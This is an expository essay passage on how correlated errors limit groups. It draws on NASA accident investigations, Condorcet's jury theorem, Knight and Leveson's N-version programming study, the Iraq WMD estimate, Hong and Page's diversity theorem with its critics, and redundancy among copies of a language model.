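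While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers turned down or cancelled the requests, partly because nobody had shown that the pictures were "mandatory". One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email saying that the refusal bordered on irresponsible, but didn't send it. His failure to send it was a result of conformity, whereas the relaxed attitude to foam strikes was the kind of normalization that Vaughan had described seven years earlier.

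The Board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident. NASA's safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, and engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe. Vaughan worked with the Board's staff, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation of her theory, but the record of foam strikes and Rocha's email don't depend on that theory.

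The repair to the joint worked, but a correct account of how people had come to tolerate the damage did not prevent the same thing from happening with another part. This is understandable, if not excusable, because most flights with a known fault succeed, and an organization that stopped for every unexplained scratch would seldom fly. Someone has to decide which surprises justify stopping, and each safe landing makes it harder to argue that the last surprise justified it.

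### Starliner

NASA's most recent major investigation of this kind concerns Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. According to NASA, Starliner launched on its first crewed test flight in June 2024 and had propulsion problems in orbit. NASA brought it back without its crew that September, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

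The investigators' report, released in February 2026, criticized managers as well as hardware. It described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded (WLRN, 2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish for two companies that could carry crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. According to The Space Review, some witnesses believed managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

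In these accounts, people raised concerns and others overrode them, which is closer to Boisjoly's experience than to Ebeling's. The debate over how to bring the crew home was vocal. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) says the investigators found breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct. Despite these problems, NASA chose the more cautious option, unlike in 1986.

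Starliner landed safely without its crew. If the astronauts had been aboard, managers could have taken the landing as evidence that faulty thrusters were an acceptable risk, much as their predecessors had done with eroded O-rings. Instead, about 20 months after the launch, NASA classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", the category it had used for *Challenger* and *Columbia*, according to Scientific American. Nobody had been hurt, but NASA (2026) said the classification recognized the potential for a significant mishap.

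## Errors that all members share, 1986–2006

Thirty-four people joined the conference call the night before *Challenger*'s launch, and none of them suggested looking at the flights without damage. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of suggesting it, there would have been a 97 percent chance that at least one of them did. That calculation fails if shared habits led all of them to look only at the damage. Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out how much a group loses when its members' errors coincide, starting from a 1785 theorem.

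### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The votes are also independent, meaning that someone who knows the right answer can't predict one member's vote any better after learning another's. Condorcet concluded that the majority becomes more likely to be right as such a group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty.

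Suppose the charity's committee has nine members, each of whom is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, five or more members will seldom be wrong on the same question, so the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. With 25 such members, the majority would be right 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose that one question in five is misleading, as the double-counted grant was for the graduates of the bookkeeping course. Each member is right 10 percent of the time on the misleading questions and 85 percent of the time on the rest. Each member's average is still 70 percent, but the majority of the nine is now right only about 80 percent of the time. The majority is right 99.4 percent of the time on the ordinary questions but less than once in a thousand on the misleading ones. Adding members pushes these two figures towards 100 percent and zero, so the majority's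 overall accuracy can approach 80 percent but never pass it.

The members of this committee do not defer to one another, and they would reach the same result if they voted from separate rooms. Checking only their individual records would also reveal nothing wrong, since each member is as accurate as before.

### Effective group size

The members now err together more often. If their errors were independent, Maria and Tom would both be wrong on 9 percent of questions (0.3 × 0.3). With the misleading questions, they are both wrong on 18 percent. Statisticians measure the excess with a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if Maria's errors have no connection with Tom's and 1 if the two always err together. The correlation is the difference between the actual joint error rate and the rate expected under independence, divided by the product of one member's error rate and success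 rate. Here that is (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43.

The effective group size is the number of independent members that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated group. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples:

effective group size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the actual number of members, and the formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. It is derived from the group's average score, where each member scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the members are independent, the variance of that average (a measure of how much it fluctuates from question to question) is one member's variance divided by N. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so an independent group would need only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) members for its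 average to fluctuate as much.

With ρ at 0.43, the nine members are worth about two independent ones. Larger groups hardly help. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N turns it into 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), and as N grows, the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero. The effective group size therefore approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. In this example the ceiling is 2.3, so a thousand such members would carry less information than three independent people. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a group to the equivalent of ten. Halving ρ doubles the ceiling, so a large group usually gains more from members who err differently than from more members of the same kind. (Lu Hong and Scott Page reached a similar conclusion by another route in 2004.)

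But no one can tell from the formula whether the majority will be right. In each of the following cases, every member is right 70 percent of the time overall.

| Questions the committee faces | ρ | Majority of nine is right | Majority of a huge group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike (each member 70% right) | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Half hard (55%), half easy (85%) | 0.11 | 81% | 100% |
| One in five misleading (10%), the rest easy (85%) | 0.43 | 80% | 80% |
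| Two in five slightly misleading (40%), the rest easy (90%) | 0.29 | 71% | 60% |

The share of questions that most members get wrong limits a large group's accuracy. When questions are hard but not misleading, members' errors are correlated, but a big enough group still gets every question right because most members answer each one correctly. In this example, slightly misleading questions do more damage than very misleading ones, despite the lower correlation, because there are twice as many of them. With the slightly misleading questions, a huge group does worse than one member picked at random, and the best committee has only three members.

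In a 1992 article, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem by proving that a majority can still do better than its average member when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. Ladha saw free speech as a way to keep the correlation low, which is plausible when people have different views to express, but not when they share a blind spot.

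### Common causes

Members who never influence each other can still have correlated votes if something else influences them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call Condorcet's independence premise "notoriously violated" and attribute the violations to such common causes. These may be evidence, such as a forged letter that every juror reads, or conditions unrelated to the question, such as a stuffy courtroom that makes every juror drowsy.

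The remedy in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* is to ask whether votes are independent once all the common causes are fixed. On the charity's committee they are, because once we know that a question is misleading, Maria's error doesn't make Tom's any more likely. But Condorcet's theorem also requires members to be right more often than not, and on a misleading question each of them is right only 10 percent of the time. Averaged over all questions, the members are right often enough, but their votes are no longer independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this problem is general, and that no interpretation of the probabilities makes both premises reasonable at once.

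Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the theorem with a more modest one, in which large groups are better than small ones but remain fallible. It assumes, roughly, that members are at least as likely to face a question they are good at as one they are equally bad at. The slightly misleading questions in the table violate this assumption, so a larger group can do worse on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that under some other theorems, too, the best group size is limited and possibly small.

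The modest theorem gives education and discussion a purpose that they lack in Condorcet's theorem, where a group can make up for its members' ignorance by adding more members. A group limited by a common cause has to reduce the number of questions that mislead its members, for example by teaching the committee to compare budget lines with each other.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers cared about independence because N-version programming relies on it. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, although that system disconnected itself when their outputs differed instead of taking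 a vote.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they emailed any questions about the specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

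Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

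Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed about 700 times in the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of almost 40.

Some of the shared faults came from mistaken ideas about geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in theory but can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

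The students did not know each other's answers and so could not have conformed, which makes this unusually clear evidence of shared blind spots. They also weren't especially alike. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose faults coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. Participants gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, so the difficulty of the problem itself was probably one cause of the shared faults.

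However, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. The inputs were like the hard questions in the table, not the misleading ones, and a larger group could overcome them. Few projects could have afforded 27 programs, but Knight and Leveson suggested that using more versions might achieve the required reliability.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They blamed a casual programming process, a small problem and inadequate testing, and said that their own six-program experiment had revealed very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their findings. They pointed out that programs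 with different faults can fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't measure independence. They also found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. That group's 64-page specification had included many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

The strongest part of the reply to Knight and Leveson's critics is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. Its programmers used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part, but the programs still did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than their opponents supposed, saying only that independence had failed for one problem, not that N-version programming was useless. The criticism about scale is stronger, because their programs were a few hundred lines long and mostly written by students, and nobody had shown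 how far the result applied to large professional systems.

A later study by Leveson and a colleague found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the shared faults, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at failure rates as low as those required of critical aircraft systems. American regulators in effect allowed these systems one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

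Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern when they gave the same problem to AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, though voting again helped.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

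The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on a year of work and more than 200 interviews. The staff tried to judge the evidence without regard to later discoveries. The committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. It blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active weapons programme, and called the result "group think". Analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. The Vindicator's *Senate report* describes an example from the committee's findings, in which analysts first took the sight of one specialized truck as a hint that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons and later concluded from it that Iraq was making them.

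The committee also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. If a conclusion rests on three judgements, each 80 percent likely given the one before, the chance that all three are correct is only about 51 percent. An analyst who treats each step as settled will be much too confident in the conclusion.

In a 2006 article, later expanded in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis objected to the senators' diagnosis of groupthink. Many analysts worked on Iraq in relative isolation, and the groups they joined were often large, with changing members, unlike the close-knit groups in Janis's theory. Jervis accepted that the senators used the word loosely to mean a general pressure to agree, but he thought they had not shown that the agreement was unreasonable. People often agree because the evidence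 points one way, and he suspected that successful estimates show as much agreement as failed ones.

Some agencies also disagreed openly. The Department of Energy disputed the claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, and the State Department's intelligence bureau was the most sceptical of the agencies about Iraq's nuclear work. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq would use drones to attack American cities with biological weapons. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) reports that the Air Force thought the drone fleet was too small, but that its analysts "were sidelined". In these disputes, as on the *Challenger* call with Boisjoly, somebody pointed out a possible mistake and the others gave the objection too little weight.

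Nobody had a comparable objection to the central claim. Jervis could find no one, among opponents of the war or analysts in the Arab world, who had explained Saddam Hussein's behaviour in a way close to what investigators now believe. The claim seemed reasonable because Saddam had used poison gas against Iran, had pursued other weapons of mass destruction before 1991, and was obstructing inspectors at the risk of an invasion. Apparently no one in the agencies thought to ask whether his plans had changed during the 1990s.

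Jervis tested the rival explanations by comparing cases. If political pressure from Washington had created the belief that Iraq had the weapons, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war should not have shared it, but they did. American analysts also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. The agreement of foreign services was weak evidence that Iraq had the weapons, because those services knew the same history and made the same assumption. In Kish's terms, the agencies had a small effective group size.

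A critic of Jervis in The New York Review of Books thought this account too forgiving. The critic argued that the administration needed a frightening estimate to persuade Congress to authorize war, and that the CIA supplied one, with "high confidence" and evidence the public couldn't see. Jervis conceded that political pressure had discouraged critical analysis and encouraged excessive certainty. But pressure explains the confident wording better than the belief that Iraq had banned weapons. The military took measures to protect its troops from chemical and biological attack, and the analysts were astonished when the search after the invasion found nothing. A private poll in 2002 would probably have exposed more doubts about the tubes and the drones, but nearly every analyst would still have written that Iraq had banned weapons.

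The agencies had formal methods for challenging assumptions and didn't use them. A devil's advocate might have made the estimate less certain, which would have mattered a great deal in a decision about war. Jervis doubted that it would have changed the conclusion, since the view that now seems correct fit the evidence of 2002 no better than the mistaken one. A devil's advocate would also have had the same old information as the other analysts, who, according to an internal review for the CIA, relied heavily on material from before late 1998, when United Nations inspectors left Iraq.

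## Hong and Page on diversity and ability, 2004–2023

If extra members of the same kind add so little, a group might do better to recruit people who think differently, even if some of them are less able. Hong and Page (2004) supported this idea with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organization that tests 1,000 applicants, who all score between 60 and 90 percent, and hires either 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. They argued that "diversity trumps ability" under certain conditions, and that the organization should then pick at random.

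They meant cognitive diversity. In their framework, problem solvers can differ in how they represent a problem and in how they search for better answers. Age, sex and ethnicity play no part in the model, and Hong and Page warned that groups with a mix of identities often have more conflict and less trust. (Field studies of real teams are a separate body of evidence.)

Conformity failures can't happen in this model because members never hide a better answer or defer to each other, and they always agree on which of two answers is better. The group fails only when there is a better answer that none of its members can find.

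### Searchers on a ring

The simulated problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each representing a possible answer with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. For example, the searcher (1, 4, 11) checks one position ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same for four positions ahead of its current position, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of its three steps leads to a higher value. A searcher's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting positions. There are 1,320 possible searchers, because the order of the steps counts.

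The searchers in a group take turns. The first goes as far as it can, the second starts where the first stopped, and so on around the group until none of them can find an improvement. Hong and Page ranked all the searchers on a ring, put the best ones in one group and a random selection in another, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Groups compared | Best searchers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|
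| Ten members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won although their members were individually slightly worse. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Members of the random group averaged 85.6, against 87.1 for the top ten. The imaginary job applicants differ in ability much more than these searchers did.

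The best searchers also resemble each other. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), a severe critique of the paper, the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation with steps up to 20 and listed the ten best searchers from one run. Three of them consisted of the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Together, the ten searchers used only 10 of the 20 step sizes, while a random group she also listed used 19.

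A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, which means the value there is higher than at every other position that any member's steps can reach. On a ring of random values, the chance that one position beats m others is 1 in m + 1. A lone searcher with three step sizes is therefore stuck at about a quarter of all positions. A group with ten different step sizes among its members is stuck at about one in 11, and a group with 19 at about one in 20. In the University of Michigan's *Random groups solve problems better than select groups*, Page explains that people's limited reasoning stifles good decisions only if they are all limited in the same way.

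### A ring small enough to work by hand

In this example, a ring has six positions with the values 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 and 6, going clockwise. Each searcher has a single step size. The table shows the final value that each searcher or pair reaches from each starting position.

| Start (value) | Step 1 alone | Step 2 alone | Step 3 alone | Two step-3 searchers | Step 1 and step 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
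| Position 1 (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position 2 (2) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Position 3 (3) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Position 4 (1) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Position 5 (5) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Position 6 (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | **4.67** | **4.67** | **5.00** | **5.00** | **5.67** |

The step-3 searcher is the best of the three. From position 2 it jumps to position 5, which is worth 5. Its next jump would take it back to position 2, so it stops. A second step-3 searcher takes over at position 5, also checks position 2, and stops.

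The mixed pair does better from the same start. The step-1 searcher moves from position 2 to position 3 and stops, because position 4 is worth less. The step-2 searcher then moves to position 5 and can't improve on that, but the step-1 searcher can move from there to position 6. Each member of this pair alone does worse than the step-3 searcher, but together they do better than any number of copies of it.

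The pair still fails from position 1, where all three kinds of searcher are stuck at a value of 4. The order of turns can also matter. If a step-3 searcher joins the pair and goes first, it moves the group from position 4 to position 1, where nobody can go any further, and the group's average drops to 5.33. No member ever accepts a worse answer, but a small improvement can lead the group to a dead end it would otherwise have avoided. Mayo-Wilson is therefore nearly right, but not entirely, to write in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"* that adding a member can never make a group in these models worse.

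### The theorem

Hong and Page's theorem concerns a list of different types of problem solver and a problem with one best answer. In plain words, it assumes the following:

- Wherever a solver starts, it ends with an answer at least as good, and going over the problem again changes nothing.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best, some type of solver on the list can improve on it.
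- One type has a higher average score than all the others.

An organization then draws solvers at random from the list, and can draw the same type any number of times. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ from a random draw of N.

Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six types of solver, and type 1 is the best. The random group is chosen by 50 throws, so it almost certainly includes all six types (the chance is over 99.9 percent). Whenever this group reaches an answer short of the best one, at least one member can improve on it. The number of answers is finite, so the group always reaches the best.

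The other group consists of the 50 best solvers from 10,000 throws of the die. Type 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so all 50 will be type 1. The first solver works until it gets stuck. Each of the other 49 starts from that point and is stuck too, because going over the problem again changes nothing. The group scores exactly what one type-1 solver would score alone, and by assumption that solver sometimes fails.

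As the pool grows, picking the best solvers produces copies of a single solver, which all get stuck in the same places, while the random group always has someone who can improve on the current solution. Hong and Page say that the best solvers are identical only in this simplified version of the theorem, and that in a more general version they are merely similar.

Mayo-Wilson gives a more everyday example. Kobe Bryant was the best player in American professional basketball in 2003, but Mayo-Wilson guesses that a team of five Bryants would have lost to five players picked at random from the league, because the random team would have included somebody who defended.

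### Thompson's objections and the replies

Thompson found a mistake in the theorem. Hong and Page had assumed that for any answer short of the best, some solver would move to a different one. But the new answer could have the same value, leaving the group no better off. The theorem holds if no two answers have the same value, but Thompson argued that this corrected version is trivial. The theorem already assumes that one solver working alone sometimes fails and that all the types working together never do, so it is hardly surprising that a group containing every type beats copies of one solver.

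The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation, because it assumes that some searcher can always improve on any position except the best. On about 99 in 100 rings of 2,000 positions, the best position is not within the 20 places after the second-best, so every possible searcher is stuck at the second-best. The assumption fails in the same way at position 1 of the six-position ring.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) describe the replies to Thompson's criticisms, including Page's in 2015 and Daniel Kuehn's in 2017. They consider the problem of ties easy to work around, and they say Page's 2007 book, *The Difference*, had already included a sufficient condition. By their account, Kuehn argued that Thompson's other points do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues treat the simulation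 as the main evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation of it. They repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings with groups of nine. Random groups averaged 94.82 and groups of the best performers averaged 92.53, and the random group scored higher on 97.6 percent of the rings.

Thompson is right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions. But the simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and Thompson reproduced the simulation's result.

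Thompson disputed what the simulation shows, arguing that the random groups won because they were random rather than diverse. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this explanation, Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. They all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The diversity measure causes the problem because it compares two searchers' lists place by place. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different because no number is in the same place, although the two searchers get stuck at the same positions. Ten searchers can get the maximum diversity score even if together they use only ten of the 20 step sizes, while ten random searchers use about 16 on average.

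Grim and colleagues instead built groups whose members together covered as many step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's colleagues, replied separately to Thompson in 2019 and found that groups that are diverse by some measures outperform random ones. Diversity therefore explains the result better than randomness does, provided that diversity means having someone who looks where the others don't.

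Thompson also pointed out that the paper's diversity measure could just as well be called "hostility", since it counts disagreements between two lists. The same simulation would then show that hostility trumps ability. This is a fair warning against applying the result to people too readily. The coverage of step sizes explains why one group of searchers gets further than another, but a manager who wants the same benefit has to find out which applicants would look in different places, and CVs don't show that.

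### When skill carries over

The values on Hong and Page's ring are random, so a searcher that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. On the first of ten rings that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best searchers used steps 4 and 12, but on the next two rings, none of the best nine used either step. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" searchers were the luckiest. Expertise should carry over to new problems, so an expert on fuel economy should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

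To create problems where skill on one could carry over to another, they made the rings smoother. They set random values at scattered positions and drew straight lines between them, so that neighbouring positions had similar values. Smoothness is the average distance between those scattered positions. As it increased, searchers that did well on one ring began to do well on others. Nearly all the best searchers used a step of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting the top, and most came to use a step of 12, which has the best chance of jumping over a valley.

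With steps up to 12, groups of the best searchers outscored random groups once the smoothness passed 4. Their advantage was consistent but small. At a smoothness of 6, they scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random groups scored 0.756.

Other changes restored the advantage of random groups. At a smoothness of 8, they again outperformed groups of the best searchers once searchers could take steps of up to 24. Random groups also gained when members, instead of working in relay, all searched at once from the same position and then moved together to the best answer anyone found. Hong and Page had said that the choice between these two methods didn't seem to matter. Small groups did relatively better with the best searchers and large groups with random ones, and in many respects mixed groups did better than either.

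Grim and colleagues conclude that diversity can trump ability but often doesn't. That is sensible but gives a manager little practical help because, as Mayo-Wilson objects, a team usually doesn't know how smooth its problem is until it has explored it. Nobody knows how varied people's methods are, either. The simulation draws searchers evenly from every possible list of steps, while people who share an education and a profession probably use a small part of that range. Even randomly selected accountants may have learned to check budgets in much the same way.

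### What the theorem leaves out

Page advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants not to simply rank them by ability. "We should seek out difference," he wrote. Grim and colleagues found Hong and Page's result cited in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces, and in arguments that recruiting more women would lead to more scientific discoveries. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that democratic deliberation among ordinary citizens can find better answers than rule by experts. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticize this use of the model.

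In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) listed 11 assumptions behind the theorem, several of which Page and Landemore had left out when they explained it to general readers. One assumption is that everyone judges answers by the same standard, which is rarely true in politics. The assumptions also imply that a large enough random group will always reach the perfect answer unanimously. Romaniega asks why anyone should accept premises that lead to such an unrealistic conclusion.

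The assumption about copies seems especially artificial. It implies that a million copies of Einstein would achieve no more than one. In reality, they would divide the work, or one would pick up an idea that another had dropped. Romaniega changed the assumptions, excluding copies among other things, and proved the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

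Romaniega goes too far, though, in saying that a group without the best solver can't outperform that solver. In an example with four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the best solver averages 0.75 and the other two average about 0.69 each. If the two weaker solvers take turns, one raises 0.25 to 0.5 and the other raises 0.5 to 0.75, so together they average about 0.81. They never reach the perfect answer unless they start there, but they beat the best solver by the theorem's own measure. This is a stronger result than the one Thompson called trivial, in which the winning random group includes a copy of the best solver.

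*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another attempt to replicate the models, concludes that they can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf writes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between the two in small groups that discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether to approve a budget.

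Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but defends the mechanism behind it, which he calls "baton-passing". One person improves an answer as far as possible, then someone with a different approach takes over. This mechanism seems worth keeping. For example, the auditor who compares the charity's budget lines with each other doesn't have to be a better bookkeeper than the committee members to improve on their work.

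### The diversity prediction theorem

Page also popularized a theorem about groups that average their members' predictions. It is an exact identity:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the predictions

The group's prediction is the mean of its members' predictions. The variance, which Page calls diversity, is the average squared distance of the predictions from that mean.

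Suppose Maria, Tom and Priya predict that 40, 55 and 70 people will attend the charity's annual dinner, and 50 come. Their errors are 10, 5 and 20, so their average squared error is (100 + 25 + 400) / 3 = 175. Their mean prediction is 55, and their predictions differ from it by 15, 0 and 15, so the variance is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. The mean prediction is 5 too high, so the group's squared error is 25, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (175 − 150).

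The proof splits each member's error into two differences, one between the member's prediction and the group's mean prediction, and one between that mean and the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged across members, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance of the predictions plus the group's squared error.

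The group's squared error is therefore never larger than its average member's, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. This is useful when nobody can tell in advance which member is best. But the group doesn't always beat its best member. Tom also said 55, so he did exactly as well as the group.

In the formula, greater diversity reduces a group's error if the average individual error stays the same. But changing the predictions usually changes both terms, so a more diverse group does not always have a smaller error. The table shows what happens when the members make other predictions and 50 people still come.

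| Predictions | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 55, 70 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 55, 55, 55 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 25, 55, 85 | 625 | 600 | 25 |
| 40, 55, 100 | 875 | 650 | 225 |

The group in the second row has no diversity and does as well as the first. In the third row, the variance is four times as large as in the first, but the individual errors have grown by the same amount, so the group is no more accurate. In the last row, Priya's prediction has risen from 70 to 100, and the group is the most diverse in the table and the least accurate. Romaniega likewise argues that ability and diversity play unequal parts in this theorem. If every member is exactly right, the group must be right too, but no amount of disagreement guarantees a good answer.

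Agreement also doesn't show that a group is accurate. If all three members had said 200, the variance would still have been zero, and they would have ordered 150 too many dinners. The variance only measures how much more accurate the group is than its average member, so averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares.

### Copies that sample at random and hold different information

An organization of copies looks a lot like the "best" group in Hong and Page's theorem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* separates two reasons why random groups can outperform the best group: diverse groups explore more, and top performers tend to be alike. The members of an organization of copies are alike however they were chosen.

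The theorem's solvers gain nothing by going over a problem again, but instances of a language model choose their words partly at random, so one may find a mistake that another missed. Suppose each instance has a one-in-ten chance of detecting that the charity's budget counts a grant twice. If 20 instances check the budget independently, at least one will find the mistake 88 percent of the time. If each instance's chance is one in 10,000, the 20 instances will find it only 0.2 percent of the time, and the charity would need about 6,900 instances for an even chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore nearly useless against mistakes that the model almost never detects.

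A company that uses many copies to look for errors should investigate each plausible objection instead of counting how many copies agree with it. On the ring, the whole group moves as soon as one member finds something better, but in a vote, the two instances out of 20 that noticed the double count would lose to the other 18.

Copies can also hold different information, which is a little like starting from different positions on the ring. Two step-3 searchers in a relay average 5.00, the same as one searcher alone, because the second starts where the first stopped. If each started from its own random position and the group kept the better result, they would average 5.44. Thompson and Romaniega both complained that the theorem rules out any sensible division of labour, but a company can easily give one instance the bank statements and another the grant letters. Dividing information this way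 should help when a fact is missing, but not when a shared method is at fault, as it was on the committee from the bookkeeping course.

Two other simulations, neither of which involved language models, suggest that copies with different information should work separately for a while before they compare answers. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) treated differences in ability and differences in knowledge separately. Groups did best when members with different abilities worked side by side. When members differed in knowledge, groups did better in the long run if similar members stayed together, because this preserved more variety across the network. In *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), agents could copy solutions from each other. Agents that chose at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform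 those that always adopted the best one available.

Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone on the ring can see the true value of a position once somebody has pointed it out, which may not hold for copies. Instances of one model might all misjudge an answer in the same way, and then one of them finding the right answer would do little good. For example, if one instance suggested deleting the second grant line, the others might check that line against the grant letter, find that they matched, and put it back.

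## Studies of diverse teams and what survived re-examination, 2007–2025

People distrust each other and split into cliques, unlike the searchers in Hong and Page's model, so a diverse human team could know more than a uniform one and still perform worse. Researchers have compared such teams since the 1960s, and the results of individual studies conflict. The examples in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) include one study that linked ethnic diversity in US federal agencies to better performance and another that linked it to worse performance.

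### Two predicted effects

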